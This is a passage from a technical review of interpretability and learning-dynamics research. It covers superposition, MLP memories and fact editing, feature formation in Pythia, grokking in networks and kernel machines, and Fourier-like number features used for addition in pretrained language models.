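A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly so. Superposition is the use of such directions to represent more features than there are dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in a small network that squeezes a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

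$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually active. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was zero on most inputs, the network stored extra features in overlapping directions.

Suppose the five directions have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The inner product is 0.309 for neighbouring directions and $-0.809$ for the others. Setting every entry of the offset $b$ to $-0.309$ cancels the overlap between neighbours.

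| Active features (value 1) | $W^{\top}h$ for features 1 to 5 | Output $x'$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the network outputs it somewhat weakened but still clearly identifiable. When features 1 and 3 are both active, the network makes a serious error and outputs feature 2, which is absent, instead of either of them. If each feature is active independently on 1% of inputs, such errors are rare, because only about 2% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active on 50% of inputs, that share rises to 84%, which makes the arrangement useless.

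Superposition makes a weight matrix harder to read. Imagine a later layer that receives $h$ and reads out all five features, using $W^{\top}$ as its weights. Its neural feature matrix is

$$WW^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&0\\0&2.5\end{pmatrix},$$

which amplifies every direction in the plane equally. Ten evenly spaced features would give the same matrix multiplied by two, so its eigenvectors reveal neither how many features there are nor where they point. Nor would it help if the AGOP matched the NFM exactly, since both matrices would then be multiples of the identity. The matrices were informative in the experiments with MLPs because those tasks had fewer relevant directions than inputs.

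The best-known reason for distrusting toy models as a guide to language models comes from Elhage and colleagues' 2022 experiments on toy models, which were tiny ReLU networks with invented features. They say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) add in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* that the 2022 experiments covered only unlimited data, where a network cannot memorise its examples.

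### MLP blocks as memories

An MLP block's weights have a more direct interpretation. Without offsets, its output is $W_Va=\sum_i a_iv_i$, where $a_i$ is the activation of hidden unit $i$ and $v_i$ is the matching column of $W_V$. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* treats each unit's input weights as a key that matches a pattern in the text, and $v_i$ as the value retrieved when that pattern occurs. The block adds this output to the residual stream, the running vector passed from layer to layer for each token. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) summarises work from 2021 and 2022 as showing that the update from a single unit, $a_iv_i$, often encodes a concept that people can recognise.

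In 2022 Kevin Meng and co-authors proposed a variant in which the whole activation vector $a$ is the key. They supported it by tracing how GPT models recall facts. They gave a model a prompt about a fact such as a landmark's location, added noise to the landmark's name so that the model could no longer answer correctly, and then restored the original value of one internal state at a time. Restoring the output of MLP blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, substantially helped the model recover the answer.

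They then changed facts by editing one matrix. To make the key $a^*$ retrieve a new value $m^*$, the simplest possible edit is

$$W_V'=W_V+\frac{(m^*-W_Va^*)\,a^{*\top}}{\lVert a^*\rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying the edited matrix by $a^*$ gives exactly $m^*$. For any other activation vector $a$, the output receives the same change multiplied by $a^*\cdot a/\lVert a^*\rVert^2$. The output for a key at right angles to $a^*$ is unaffected, while the output for a key with a ratio of 0.1 receives a tenth of the change. An edit therefore also affects facts with similar keys, and Meng's version limits this effect by accounting for which keys are common.

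Both experiments are interventions in a transformer, but they don't show that a particular layer stores a particular fact. In 2023 Peter Hase and co-authors found that tracing was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit, and that edits could succeed in layers where tracing had found little. A successful edit shows that changing certain weights is enough to change the answer, but the original answer might have depended partly or entirely on other weights.

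Researchers also still disagree about whether the single unit is the right thing to interpret. According to Elhage and colleagues, units that match one clean feature seem to be rare in large language models, as superposition would predict. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* defends the older view that single units are the right thing to interpret. It compares the memories with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

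### Groups of hidden units

Shafran and colleagues look for features in groups of units that tend to be active together. They object that an SAE learns its directions from scratch, with no explicit tie to the computations of the model. Their method, semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, works directly on the hidden activations of an MLP block. They collect the activations for many tokens as the columns of a matrix $A$ and approximate it as

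$$A\approx ZY,\qquad Y\ge 0.$$

Each column of $Z$ describes a group of units, and the algorithm keeps only its largest entries. The matrix $Y$ records how strongly each group contributes to each token. The entries of $Y$ cannot be negative, so groups can only add to an activation pattern. This tends to give parts that people can recognise. Multiplying a column of $Z$ by $W_V$ shows what the group adds to the residual stream.

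The researchers applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, with 100 to 400 groups per layer. To label a group, they asked another language model to describe the texts that activated it most strongly. They then generated new sentences with and without the described concept. More than 75% of the groups matched the activations better for sentences with the concept than for sentences without it. This is a weak test, since an irrelevant group would pass about half the time. However, the scores generally matched or exceeded those of published SAEs. The groups also steered the models' output towards their concepts more effectively than SAE features did.

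The groups of units for the seven days of the week shared a common core, and each group also had units of its own. The researchers amplified these units in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Monday's own units raised the logit of "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered those of the other six days. The separation was not perfect, since amplifying Thursday's own units raised the logit of "Thursday" by 4.5 but also raised that of "Wednesday" by 0.6.

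This is causal evidence about MLP blocks in a language model. It also helps explain why single units are hard to interpret, because a unit in the core takes part in seven concepts. It is less clear how far the method extends. A few hundred groups can cover only a small part of what a layer represents, and Shafran and colleagues had not tested more than 500. The factorisation can also give different solutions from different starting values.

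### Reading the weights of a bilinear block

All these methods need a body of text to produce activations, so they may miss whatever that text fails to trigger. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, change the architecture so that they can analyse the weights themselves. Many current language models use gated MLP blocks, which multiply the inputs by two matrices, pass one result through a nonlinear function and multiply the two results unit by unit. A bilinear block omits the nonlinear function:

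$$g(x)=(Wx)\odot(Vx),$$

where $\odot$ denotes multiplication unit by unit. An output matrix then combines the units as usual. Every output is now a sum of products of pairs of inputs. For any chosen output direction, a symmetric matrix $Q$ collects the coefficients, and its eigenvectors $v_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ give

$$x^{\top}Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2 .$$

This is the block's exact computation, rewritten as a sum of independent terms. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, a few input directions account for most of the output.

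Negation is a good example. Let $x_1$ indicate a word such as "not", and let $x_2$ indicate that the text is heading towards a negative word. A block that should respond only to the combination can compute

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

The two squares cancel if only one input is 1, and the output is 1 if both are. Pearce and colleagues found almost this arrangement in a six-layer transformer trained on simple children's stories. One output feature, active on words such as "not" and "never", promoted words such as "good" and "safe". Its matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and $-0.66$, and those two terms alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation. The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit.

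Their broader result covers that model and two larger ones, with 12 and 16 layers, trained on web text. On inputs where a feature was active, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's strength, and for most features two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75. The multi-index model may therefore suit a single feature computed by one MLP block, even though it seems a poor fit for next-word prediction as a whole. But a correlation of 0.75 leaves over 40% of the variance unexplained, and the fit was worse on inputs where the feature was inactive.

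The method still relies partly on activations. In the language models, the output directions came from SAEs, which had to be trained on text, and the approximations improved greatly when the SAEs trained for longer. The method also doesn't apply to existing models with ordinary gated blocks. Switching to bilinear blocks seems to do little harm to performance, at least at this scale. They reached the same loss for the same training time and a marginally worse loss for the same amount of data.

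### When features form in pretraining

To find out when features appear, Ge and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. They trained a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that decomposes the activations of several snapshots at once. Each feature has one activation value per token but a separate vector for each snapshot, and the length of that vector shows how strongly the feature is present in that snapshot. They studied a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of the much larger Pythia-6.9B, using 32 snapshots from step 0 to step 143,000.

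Some features existed in the random network before training and later faded. In both models, most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Feature directions also changed drastically at about that time, becoming nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. From then on the directions rotated slowly, and most features persisted for more than 60% of the snapshots.

The loss had already fallen rapidly before step 1,000, as the models learned how often each token occurs and which tokens follow which. It approached the lowest value that these statistics allow. Ge and colleagues therefore divide pretraining into a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase. These names depend on what "feature" means. In the theorists' geometric sense, a model is already learning features when its representation changes to capture pairs of tokens. The crosscoder detects only features in a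 narrower sense, sparse directions that it can follow across snapshots.

Simpler features tended to appear first. Features that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which recognise a repeated token and help predict what followed it last time, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits earlier research, which found that the attention heads behind induction depend on heads that look at the previous token. However, when a language model scored the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features, the correlation between complexity and the time of peak strength was only 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variance.

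These results resemble the staged learning of small networks, but mainly at the level of behaviour. Some features appeared abruptly and others grew gradually, so the stages of a staircase function describe only some of them. Ge and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the model's output. On sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", removing a few tens of the features that contributed most to choosing a plural verb was enough to disrupt the choice. Features for plural nouns formed before features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Nobody tested whether the later features would still appear if the plural features were prevented from forming, and a staircase explanation requires that test.

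Features also formed at different times in other studies. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports that particular concepts emerge at clear thresholds of training time and model size. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), features that detected specific tokens came to detect whole grammatical classes, and this development continued even after the model's accuracy had levelled off. A test score can therefore stay flat while the representation is still changing, much as the training loss did not show whether a network was rich or lazy.

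The dictionaries used to measure features add some uncertainty of their own. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that dictionaries trained from different random seeds learn partly different features, so matching separate dictionaries across snapshots is error-prone. A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by fitting one dictionary to all the snapshots, but a different random seed could still give a different list of features.

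### Why training produces what researchers find

Learning theorists' main reply is that researchers can identify the weekday units, amplify them and observe the result without learning why gradient descent gave the seven days a shared core. Simon and colleagues argue that interpretability research has mostly described the mechanisms in trained networks, and that how and why these mechanisms form is still largely an open question. They compare the study of training to the study of evolution in biology, which explains how organs came to exist as well as what they do.

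They also point out that interpretability rests on assumptions that a theory of training could test. One is locality, the idea that a mechanism occupies a particular part of the network. In the experiments on editing facts, researchers traced a fact to certain layers but could also change it elsewhere. If a theory could predict when training concentrates a fact in one place, researchers would know when to trust a trace.

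Simon and colleagues concede that theorists, who work with simplified data, need help in return, and that discoveries in trained models give them specific things to explain. This seems a fair division of labour, but it is still largely a plan, since no existing theory derives the weekday core or the negation circuit.

Word associations are an exception, at least at the start of training. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) derive them from the statistics of natural text for a transformer with attention layers but no MLP blocks. The derivation assumes that the weights start at or near zero.

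1. The model at first gives each of the $|\mathcal V|$ tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, $1/|\mathcal V|$.
2. Gradient descent compares this guess with the text. For a token $i$ followed by a token $j$, the average push on the output weight from $i$ to $j$ is
$$\bar B_{ij}=P(i)\,P(j\mid i)-\frac{P(i)}{|\mathcal V|},$$
which is positive if $j$ follows $i$ more often than a uniform guess would suggest. After $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the output matrix is approximately $s\eta\bar B$.
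3. The value matrix determines what attention passes on from earlier tokens. Its gradient runs through the output matrix, so it stays close to zero until the output matrix has grown. It then grows in proportion to $\eta^2$, and it combines $\bar B$ with a table of which words tend to occur earlier in the same text.
4. The gradient for the attention weights, which decide where to look, runs through both of the other matrices. Their growth is therefore proportional to $\eta^4$.

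As in a staircase function, each set of weights can start to grow only once simpler ones have grown, but here this applies to real text and a model with attention. In a collection of children's stories, the table of earlier words links "fish" to "pond" and "lake". The product $\bar B^{\top}\bar B$, which also appears in the attention weights, links words that follow similar words, such as "happy" and "sad".

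With the settings of the paper's own experiment (three layers, sequences of 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005), the theorem covers only about five training steps. In practice, the formulas stayed accurate for much longer, with the cosine similarity between predicted and learned weights above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. With a learning rate ten times as high, the similarity was still above 0.7 after 100 passes, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

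Im and colleagues then examined Pythia-1.4B, which does have MLP blocks. They could not compare its weights with the formulas directly, so they compared patterns of similarity between tokens. Early in training, the match was very strong in every layer for the token representations and in all but the first layer for attention. It then weakened gradually, starting in the earlier layers.

They repeated the analysis of the representations without the output of each layer's own MLP block. The result hardly changed, except in the first layer. They suggest that early in training the MLP blocks function much like attention's value matrix. If so, studying the first associations that a language model learns would reveal little that is specific to MLPs. But these comparisons stop at step 512, before most of the features that Ge and colleagues tracked in other Pythia models had begun to form.

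## Modular arithmetic, delayed generalisation and addition in language models

Addition is a good test of whether findings about small networks carry over to large ones because, unlike next-word prediction, it follows a known rule, and language models learn it from their training data. Researchers have analysed MLPs, RFMs, small transformers and pretrained language models that add numbers. In all four they found periodic features, which rise and fall at regular intervals as the number increases.

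The small models usually learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 5, for example, $3+4=2$, because 7 leaves a remainder of 2. The addition table for modulus $p$ has only $p^2$ entries, and experimenters train the model on a random part of it and test it on the rest. In 2022 Alethea Power and co-authors reported that small networks could reach perfect training accuracy on such tables while failing on the unseen entries, then start to get those right after much more training. This delayed rise in test accuracy is called grokking.

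The model receives each number as a list with a 1 in that number's position and 0s elsewhere, rather than as a quantity. Modulo 5, the number 3 is $(0,0,0,1,0)$, and a question is two such lists joined together. In this code 3 is no closer to 4 than to 0, so the model has to learn from the examples that the numbers form a cycle.

### The periodic solution

One way to add modulo $p$ is to place the numbers evenly around a circle, with $a$ at the angle $2\pi a/p$. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn takes care of the wrap-around. To answer $a+b$, the model scores every candidate $c$ by how closely its angle matches the sum:

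$$\text{score}(c)=\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{p}\Big).$$

For $3+4$ modulo 5, the scores are as follows.

| Candidate $c$ | $7-c$ | Angle, without full turns | $\cos(2\pi(7-c)/5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 144° | −0.81 |
| 1 | 6 | 72° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 5 | 0° | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 288° | 0.31 |
| 4 | 3 | 216° | −0.81 |

The highest score goes to $c=2$, the correct answer. A network has to build this score from separate inputs for $a$ and $b$, which it can do with products. Writing $\theta=2\pi/p$,

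$$\cos\theta(a+b)=\cos\theta a\,\cos\theta b-\sin\theta a\,\sin\theta b,$$

and a similar identity gives the sine. The first layer can compute $\cos\theta a$ and the other three terms as weighted sums of its inputs. Hidden units that square their input supply the products, because $(u+v)^2-(u-v)^2=4uv$, the same trick that the bilinear block used for negation. The output weights for $c$ then contribute $\cos\theta c$ and $\sin\theta c$.

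A single wave works for a small modulus, but modulo 61 the second-best candidate scores $\cos(2\pi/61)\approx0.995$ against 1 for the correct answer, so a little noise would be enough to change which scores higher. Using several waves, $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$ for different whole numbers $k$, widens the gap. If the model adds the waves for every $k$ from 0 to $p-1$, the correct answer scores $p$ and every other candidate scores 0. This is the Fourier multiplication algorithm, although trained networks can work with only some of the waves.

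In 2023 Neel Nanda and co-authors reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had grokked modular addition and concluded that the model used this method, now often called the Clock. Another group soon found small transformers that combined their waves differently, using a method the group named the Pizza algorithm. Finding periodic features in a network therefore narrows down how it might compute the answer, but doesn't identify the exact method.

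### A star that reveals the label

Radhakrishnan and colleagues produced an effect similar to grokking without arithmetic, using 553 photographs, 500 of airplanes and 53 of trucks. As in their shortcut experiment, a small star in the corner indicated the label. An MLP with two hidden layers soon reached nearly 100% training accuracy, but its accuracy on a balanced test set of 1,600 images stayed at about 80%. As training continued, the first layer's NFM came to emphasise the pixels of the star, and test accuracy rose to 99.38%.

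An RFM fitted the same training images perfectly from the first round, but its test accuracy was 55.8%, compared with 50% for always answering "airplane". Further rounds raised test accuracy to 100%, and the RFM's matrix also came to highlight the star.

In both models, test accuracy rose because the features changed after the model had fitted its training data. But the feature was a shortcut, so the late improvement did not come from recognising airplanes and trucks any better. The MLP's test accuracy started at 80%, whereas models that grok modular arithmetic start near zero.

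### Grokking without a neural network

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, trained RFMs on the arithmetic task. An ordinary kernel machine does very badly on this task because it measures the similarity of two questions by the number of positions in which they agree. Modulo 5, the questions $(3,4)$ and $(2,0)$ have the same answer but agree in neither position. Questions that agree in exactly one position, such as $(3,4)$ and $(3,1)$, always have different answers. So the training examples most similar to a new question by this measure all point to wrong answers.

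The main experiments used a modulus of 61, so each question was a list of 122 numbers. The researchers ran the RFM for 30 rounds, using the square root of the AGOP to reweight the inputs. With a quadratic kernel, training loss was zero in every round. Test accuracy stayed near zero for about the first eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%. Subtraction, multiplication and division gave the same pattern.

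Some researchers have argued that sudden jumps of this kind are an artefact of measuring accuracy, which gives no credit for a near miss. Here the test loss was flat as well, even when the researchers looked only at the output for the correct answer. The feature matrix, on the other hand, had been changing steadily from the start. For addition and subtraction it ended up with the form

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}A&C^{\top}\\C&A\end{pmatrix},$$

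where each block has 61 rows and columns. The block $A$ has one value along its diagonal and another everywhere else. The block $C$ is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted by one place, with the last entry moving round to the front. An entry of $C$ therefore depends only on how far apart its row and column are around the cycle. (The paper also counts the mirror-image pattern, in which an entry depends on the sum of the two positions.)

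A simplified case shows what such a matrix does for a kernel machine. Let $A=0$, and let $g(c-r)$ be the entry of $C$ in row $r$ and column $c$. The quadratic kernel then gives two questions $(a,b)$ and $(a',b')$ the similarity

$$\big[g(a-b')+g(a'-b)\big]^2 .$$

If the two questions have the same answer, then $a-b'=a'-b$ modulo $p$, and the two terms inside the brackets are equal. If the values of $g$ are random numbers with mean zero and variance $v$, the similarity averages about $4v$ for questions with the same answer and about $2v$ for the rest. This difference allows the kernel machine to compare sums, whereas it initially compared symbols.

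The waves come from the circulant structure, because the eigenvectors of any circulant matrix are sines and cosines around the cycle. Mallinar and colleagues prove that a kernel machine with suitable circulant blocks carries out the Fourier multiplication algorithm exactly. Their proof uses a different matrix for each possible answer and assumes training on the whole table, so it does not explain how an RFM with one matrix fills in entries missing from its training data.

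For multiplication and division, the matrices looked disordered until the researchers rearranged their rows and columns. Modulo 5, the powers $2^1,2^2,2^3,2^4$ are 2, 4, 3 and 1. Multiplying two of these numbers adds their exponents, so $3\times4$ is $2^3\times2^2=2^5$, which is 2. When the rows and columns were ordered by exponent, the circulant pattern reappeared.

MLPs with one hidden layer of units that squared their input behaved much like the RFMs when trained on half of the table. They reached 100% training accuracy well before test accuracy rose above zero. Their first-layer NFMs were also block-circulant and had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 with the square root of the AGOP.

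An RFM has no layers and solves each round by linear algebra, with no gradient descent, no gradual shrinking of weights and no training loss left to reduce. An explanation of grokking that relies on any of these might be right about a particular network, but it cannot explain grokking in general. In 2024, another group reported grokking in Gaussian processes and linear regression, which supports the same conclusion. The RFM result is weaker evidence about the AGOP's role, since RFMs that use the FACT matrix instead also solve modular addition.

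### Supplying the structure in advance

If circulant features are what the models lack during the plateau, giving them such features at the start should remove the delay. Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with a block-circulant matrix built from random numbers, which contained no information about which questions were in the training set. A standard Gaussian kernel machine then learned modular addition and multiplication, and did better than RFMs that learned their own features.

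MLPs also learned faster with transformed inputs. When trained on 17.5% of the table, they reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, whereas MLPs with ordinary inputs had not reached it after 3,000. This shows that circulant structure is enough to make the task easy, but not how a network finds that structure by itself.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on the second question. Networks often need weight decay to grok. The researchers replaced it with a penalty on the trace of the AGOP, which is the average squared sensitivity of the output to the input. Networks that had generalised poorly without any penalty now grokked. The ansatz predicts this, since it makes the trace of the NFM rise and fall with that of the AGOP, but so does the more ordinary idea that smoother functions generalise better. The trace adds up sensitivity in all directions,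 so a test of the ansatz would need to change the directions themselves.

### Does grokking begin with lazy training?

The gradual change in the feature matrices fits an explanation that Tanishq Kumar and co-authors proposed in 2023. On their account, a network first fits the training data in the lazy regime, using its initial features, which are useless for new questions. It then moves slowly into the rich regime and learns features that generalise. The first round of an RFM is literally in the lazy regime, because it is an ordinary kernel machine.

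Kumar and co-authors tested the idea by multiplying the network's output by a number $\alpha$, as in the student-teacher experiments on lazy training. A larger $\alpha$ should make the early phase lazier and the delay longer. With squared error and plain gradient descent, training steps grow roughly as $\alpha^2$, so they divided the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ to keep steps comparable.

Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, point out that this correction goes wrong with AdamW, the optimiser most people use for transformers. They used it to train one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, which already cancels most of the factor $\alpha$. Dividing the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ as well makes the steps far too small when $\alpha$ is large. It also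 weakens weight decay, which standard software multiplies by the learning rate. With $\alpha=10$, the step size and weight decay both fall by a factor of 100. Either change slows grokking, whether or not the network is lazy.

With the correction, a larger $\alpha$ did lengthen the delay. With a fixed learning rate, a larger $\alpha$ instead made the transformer generalise sooner. The internal representation of the training examples changed substantially throughout, including while the test loss was high. The researchers conclude that these transformers are in the rich regime for most of training.

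That is a serious problem for the lazy-to-rich account of transformers, but the original experiments remain valid because the correction holds for squared error and plain gradient descent. A network could also spend the plateau changing its features only to memorise the training set better. However, Mallinar and colleagues found that the matrices in both RFMs and MLPs became steadily more circulant for several rounds or passes before test loss improved, which suggests that useful features were forming before there was any visible gain in accuracy.

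Architecture also strongly affected the delay. Singh and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, at different points in the transformer. The model generalised fastest when they normalised the input to the MLP block. They argue that an MLP block can memorise examples by relying on the length of its input vector, and that normalisation removes this option. To test this, they measured how removing the length information changed an ordinary transformer's training loss at different stages, without altering the training itself. The loss rose sharply during the memorising phase but much less once the model generalised. When they normalised only the inputs that determine where the model attends, it failed to generalise within 10,000 passes. The four main variants, three with normalisation and one without, all ended with periodic number representations, so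 normalisation affected when the models learned the solution more than which solution they learned.

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, approaches grokking as a choice between two solutions that fit the training data equally well. Around each solution there is a region of weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. Up to logarithmic factors, the volume of this region shrinks as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. A small $\lambda$ means that many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well. A Bayesian learner with $n$ examples weighs solutions by

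$$F=nL+\lambda\log n,$$

where $L$ is the training loss and lower values of $F$ are better. Between two solutions with the same loss, it prefers the one with smaller $\lambda$ by a factor of $n^{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}$.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) describes grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a high learning coefficient $\lambda$ to a generalising one with a low $\lambda$. The evidence comes from MLPs with squaring units that learned addition modulo 53. In 100 runs, the estimated $\lambda$ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen questions climbed, even though the estimate used only training data.

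Cullen and colleagues' formulas support the argument less well than their measurements do. With modulus $p$ and $K$ hidden units, the coefficient is at most $\tfrac12pK$ for the memorising solution and $\tfrac12K(3p-1)$ for a typical solution with learned features. For the network in the experiment, which had 1,024 hidden units, these come to 27,136 and 80,896, but the argument needs the second value to be smaller. The mismatch is probably because the first formula treats the hidden layer as frozen and counts only the output weights. They describe the second as a reference value that would fall if several hidden units did the same job, but the order would reverse only if fewer than 344 of the 1,024 units were distinct.

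The theory also does not cover timing. It ranks solutions and explicitly leaves out how gradient descent moves from one to the other. It therefore complements the lazy-to-rich account, which is about timing, but does not settle the dispute between that account and its critics. For now, the best-supported claim is only that models grok when they fit the data before their features are good enough to generalise. How lazy the early phase is seems to depend on the loss and the optimiser.

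### Waves in pretrained language models

In base 10, the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10, so waves could help a language model with ordinary addition even though ordinary addition has no wrap-around. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in GPT-2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. They had fine-tuned it on sums of numbers up to 260, where it reached 99.74% accuracy.

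Their running example was $15+93$. Suppose three equally strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 each peak at the correct answer, 108. Adding their heights gives 108 a score of 3, while 107 scores only 0.12 and 106 scores 0.5. But 98 and 118 also score 3, because these short waves determine only the last digit. Longer waves are needed to determine the approximate size of the answer.

To check that the model needs both short waves (periods up to about 10) and long ones, Zhou and colleagues filtered out one kind or the other from the outputs of its MLP blocks, its attention layers or both. Accuracy changed as follows.

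| Waves removed | From MLP blocks | From attention | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Short | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

The model made the expected kinds of errors. Without long waves in the MLP blocks, it often missed by 10, 50 or 100 but kept the right last digit. Without short waves in attention, it missed by less than 6. In this model, then, the MLP blocks mainly estimate the size of the answer, and attention does most of the modular arithmetic.

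The waves came from pretraining. GPT-2-XL, trained on the same sums from random weights, reached 94.44% accuracy but showed no such waves, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 53.95% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs when the researchers gave it fixed number vectors from a pretrained model. As in the experiment with random circulant matrices, a better encoding of the numbers allowed a model to generalise where it had struggled before.

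Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning them. They fitted the internal representation of each number $a$ from 0 to 99 with nine quantities, which were $a$ itself and a sine and cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a generalised helix because a line combined with a circle makes a helix.

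They then tested whether the models use the helix. They ran GPT-J on a sum, replaced its representation of the first number with the fitted helix for a different number, and measured how far the score of the new correct answer rose. The helix raised the score by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 for the different number's real representation and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. Deleting the helix's directions from the representation did about as much damage as deleting the whole representation. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general-purpose compression of the same size, so the representations of numbers must have further structure that the helix does not capture.

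In GPT-J, attention heads carry the two helices to the last token, MLP blocks 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and MLP blocks 19 to 27 convert this into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this process as the Clock, but acknowledge that they could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that distinguishes it from alternative algorithms. They also give the MLP blocks a larger role than Zhou and colleagues did, perhaps because the models and their training differed.

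Other researchers doubt that models use a single algorithm. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models rely on a "bag of heuristics", in which individual hidden units follow simple rules, such as promoting answers within a certain range or with a certain pattern of digits. The two views overlap, since a unit that responds to even sums follows a simple rule and its response is also a wave with period 2.

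Finding waves in a model's number vectors is, by itself, weak evidence that the model uses them for arithmetic. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports the same peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in language models that are not transformers and in classical word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed vector and do no arithmetic. Ordinary text seems to be enough to produce them. The paper therefore treats as a separate question whether a simple linear readout can recover a number's remainder from its vector.

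### Six months after August

Language models also represent months and weekdays as circles. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, when asked for the month six months after August, adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the machinery it uses for ordinary sums. Later layers then convert 14 into February. The model does not move halfway round a circle of twelve, as a small transformer might when adding modulo 12.

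The main evidence comes from copying part of the model's internal state from one prompt to another. The researchers first located a small subspace that carried the result of the calculation. When they copied its contents at layer 18 from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. For months, copying produced the expected answer about as often as the model answered such questions correctly on its own.

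Copying in the other direction, from the month question into an unrelated sum, made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114, in more than 60% of cases, and never a month. Questions with sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but copying from them produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the sum modulo 12 at this stage. Even when the model answered a month question wrongly, as it did for twenty months after October, copying often revealed the correct sum (30 in that example), so the mistake must have come in the conversion to a month.

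Periodic features, or waves, encode the sum. Feucht and colleagues trained linear readouts for these waves on plain addition, then used them to overwrite the waves in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers shifted towards those that matched the new sum, but only when they made the waves ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that other parts of the representation also matter. They traced the calculation to 28 hidden units in the MLP block of layer 18, about 0.2% of the block. These units formed separate clusters, each computing the sum for a wave of a different period.

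The periods were 2, 5, 10 and other values that suit base 10, rather than 7 or 12. Llama was also surprisingly unable to do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24, the kind of task that small networks grok.

### How closely the four kinds of model match

Grokking behaviour occurs in MLPs, RFMs and small transformers. The work on pretrained models gives no evidence that they grok too, because it examines how finished models add rather than when they learned to. Llama also fails at explicit modular arithmetic, so it is doubtful that it even performs the same task as the smaller models.

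The internal structure matches more closely, though unevenly. MLPs and RFMs learn the same block-circulant pattern on the same data, and in the MLPs the NFM follows the square root of the AGOP. Small transformers have periodic number vectors, as expected from the same cyclic task. Pretrained models have periodic number vectors too, but their periods seem to come from decimal notation, and GPT-2-XL learned addition to 94% accuracy without them. These similarities do not yet amount to a shared quantitative law.

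Filtering, copying and overwriting show that periodic features help produce the answers in several pretrained models, but they do not show what makes those features form. The ansatz offers an explanation for MLPs, but none of these interventions tests it in a language model. The closest thing to a common cause is a good encoding of numbers, which helped both an MLP with circulant inputs and GPT-2 with pretrained vectors. However, pretrained vectors contain much besides periodic components, including the size of each number. A sharper test would remove only the periodic components from those vectors and train GPT-2 on the same sums again.

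## In-context learning and fine-tuning without feature learning

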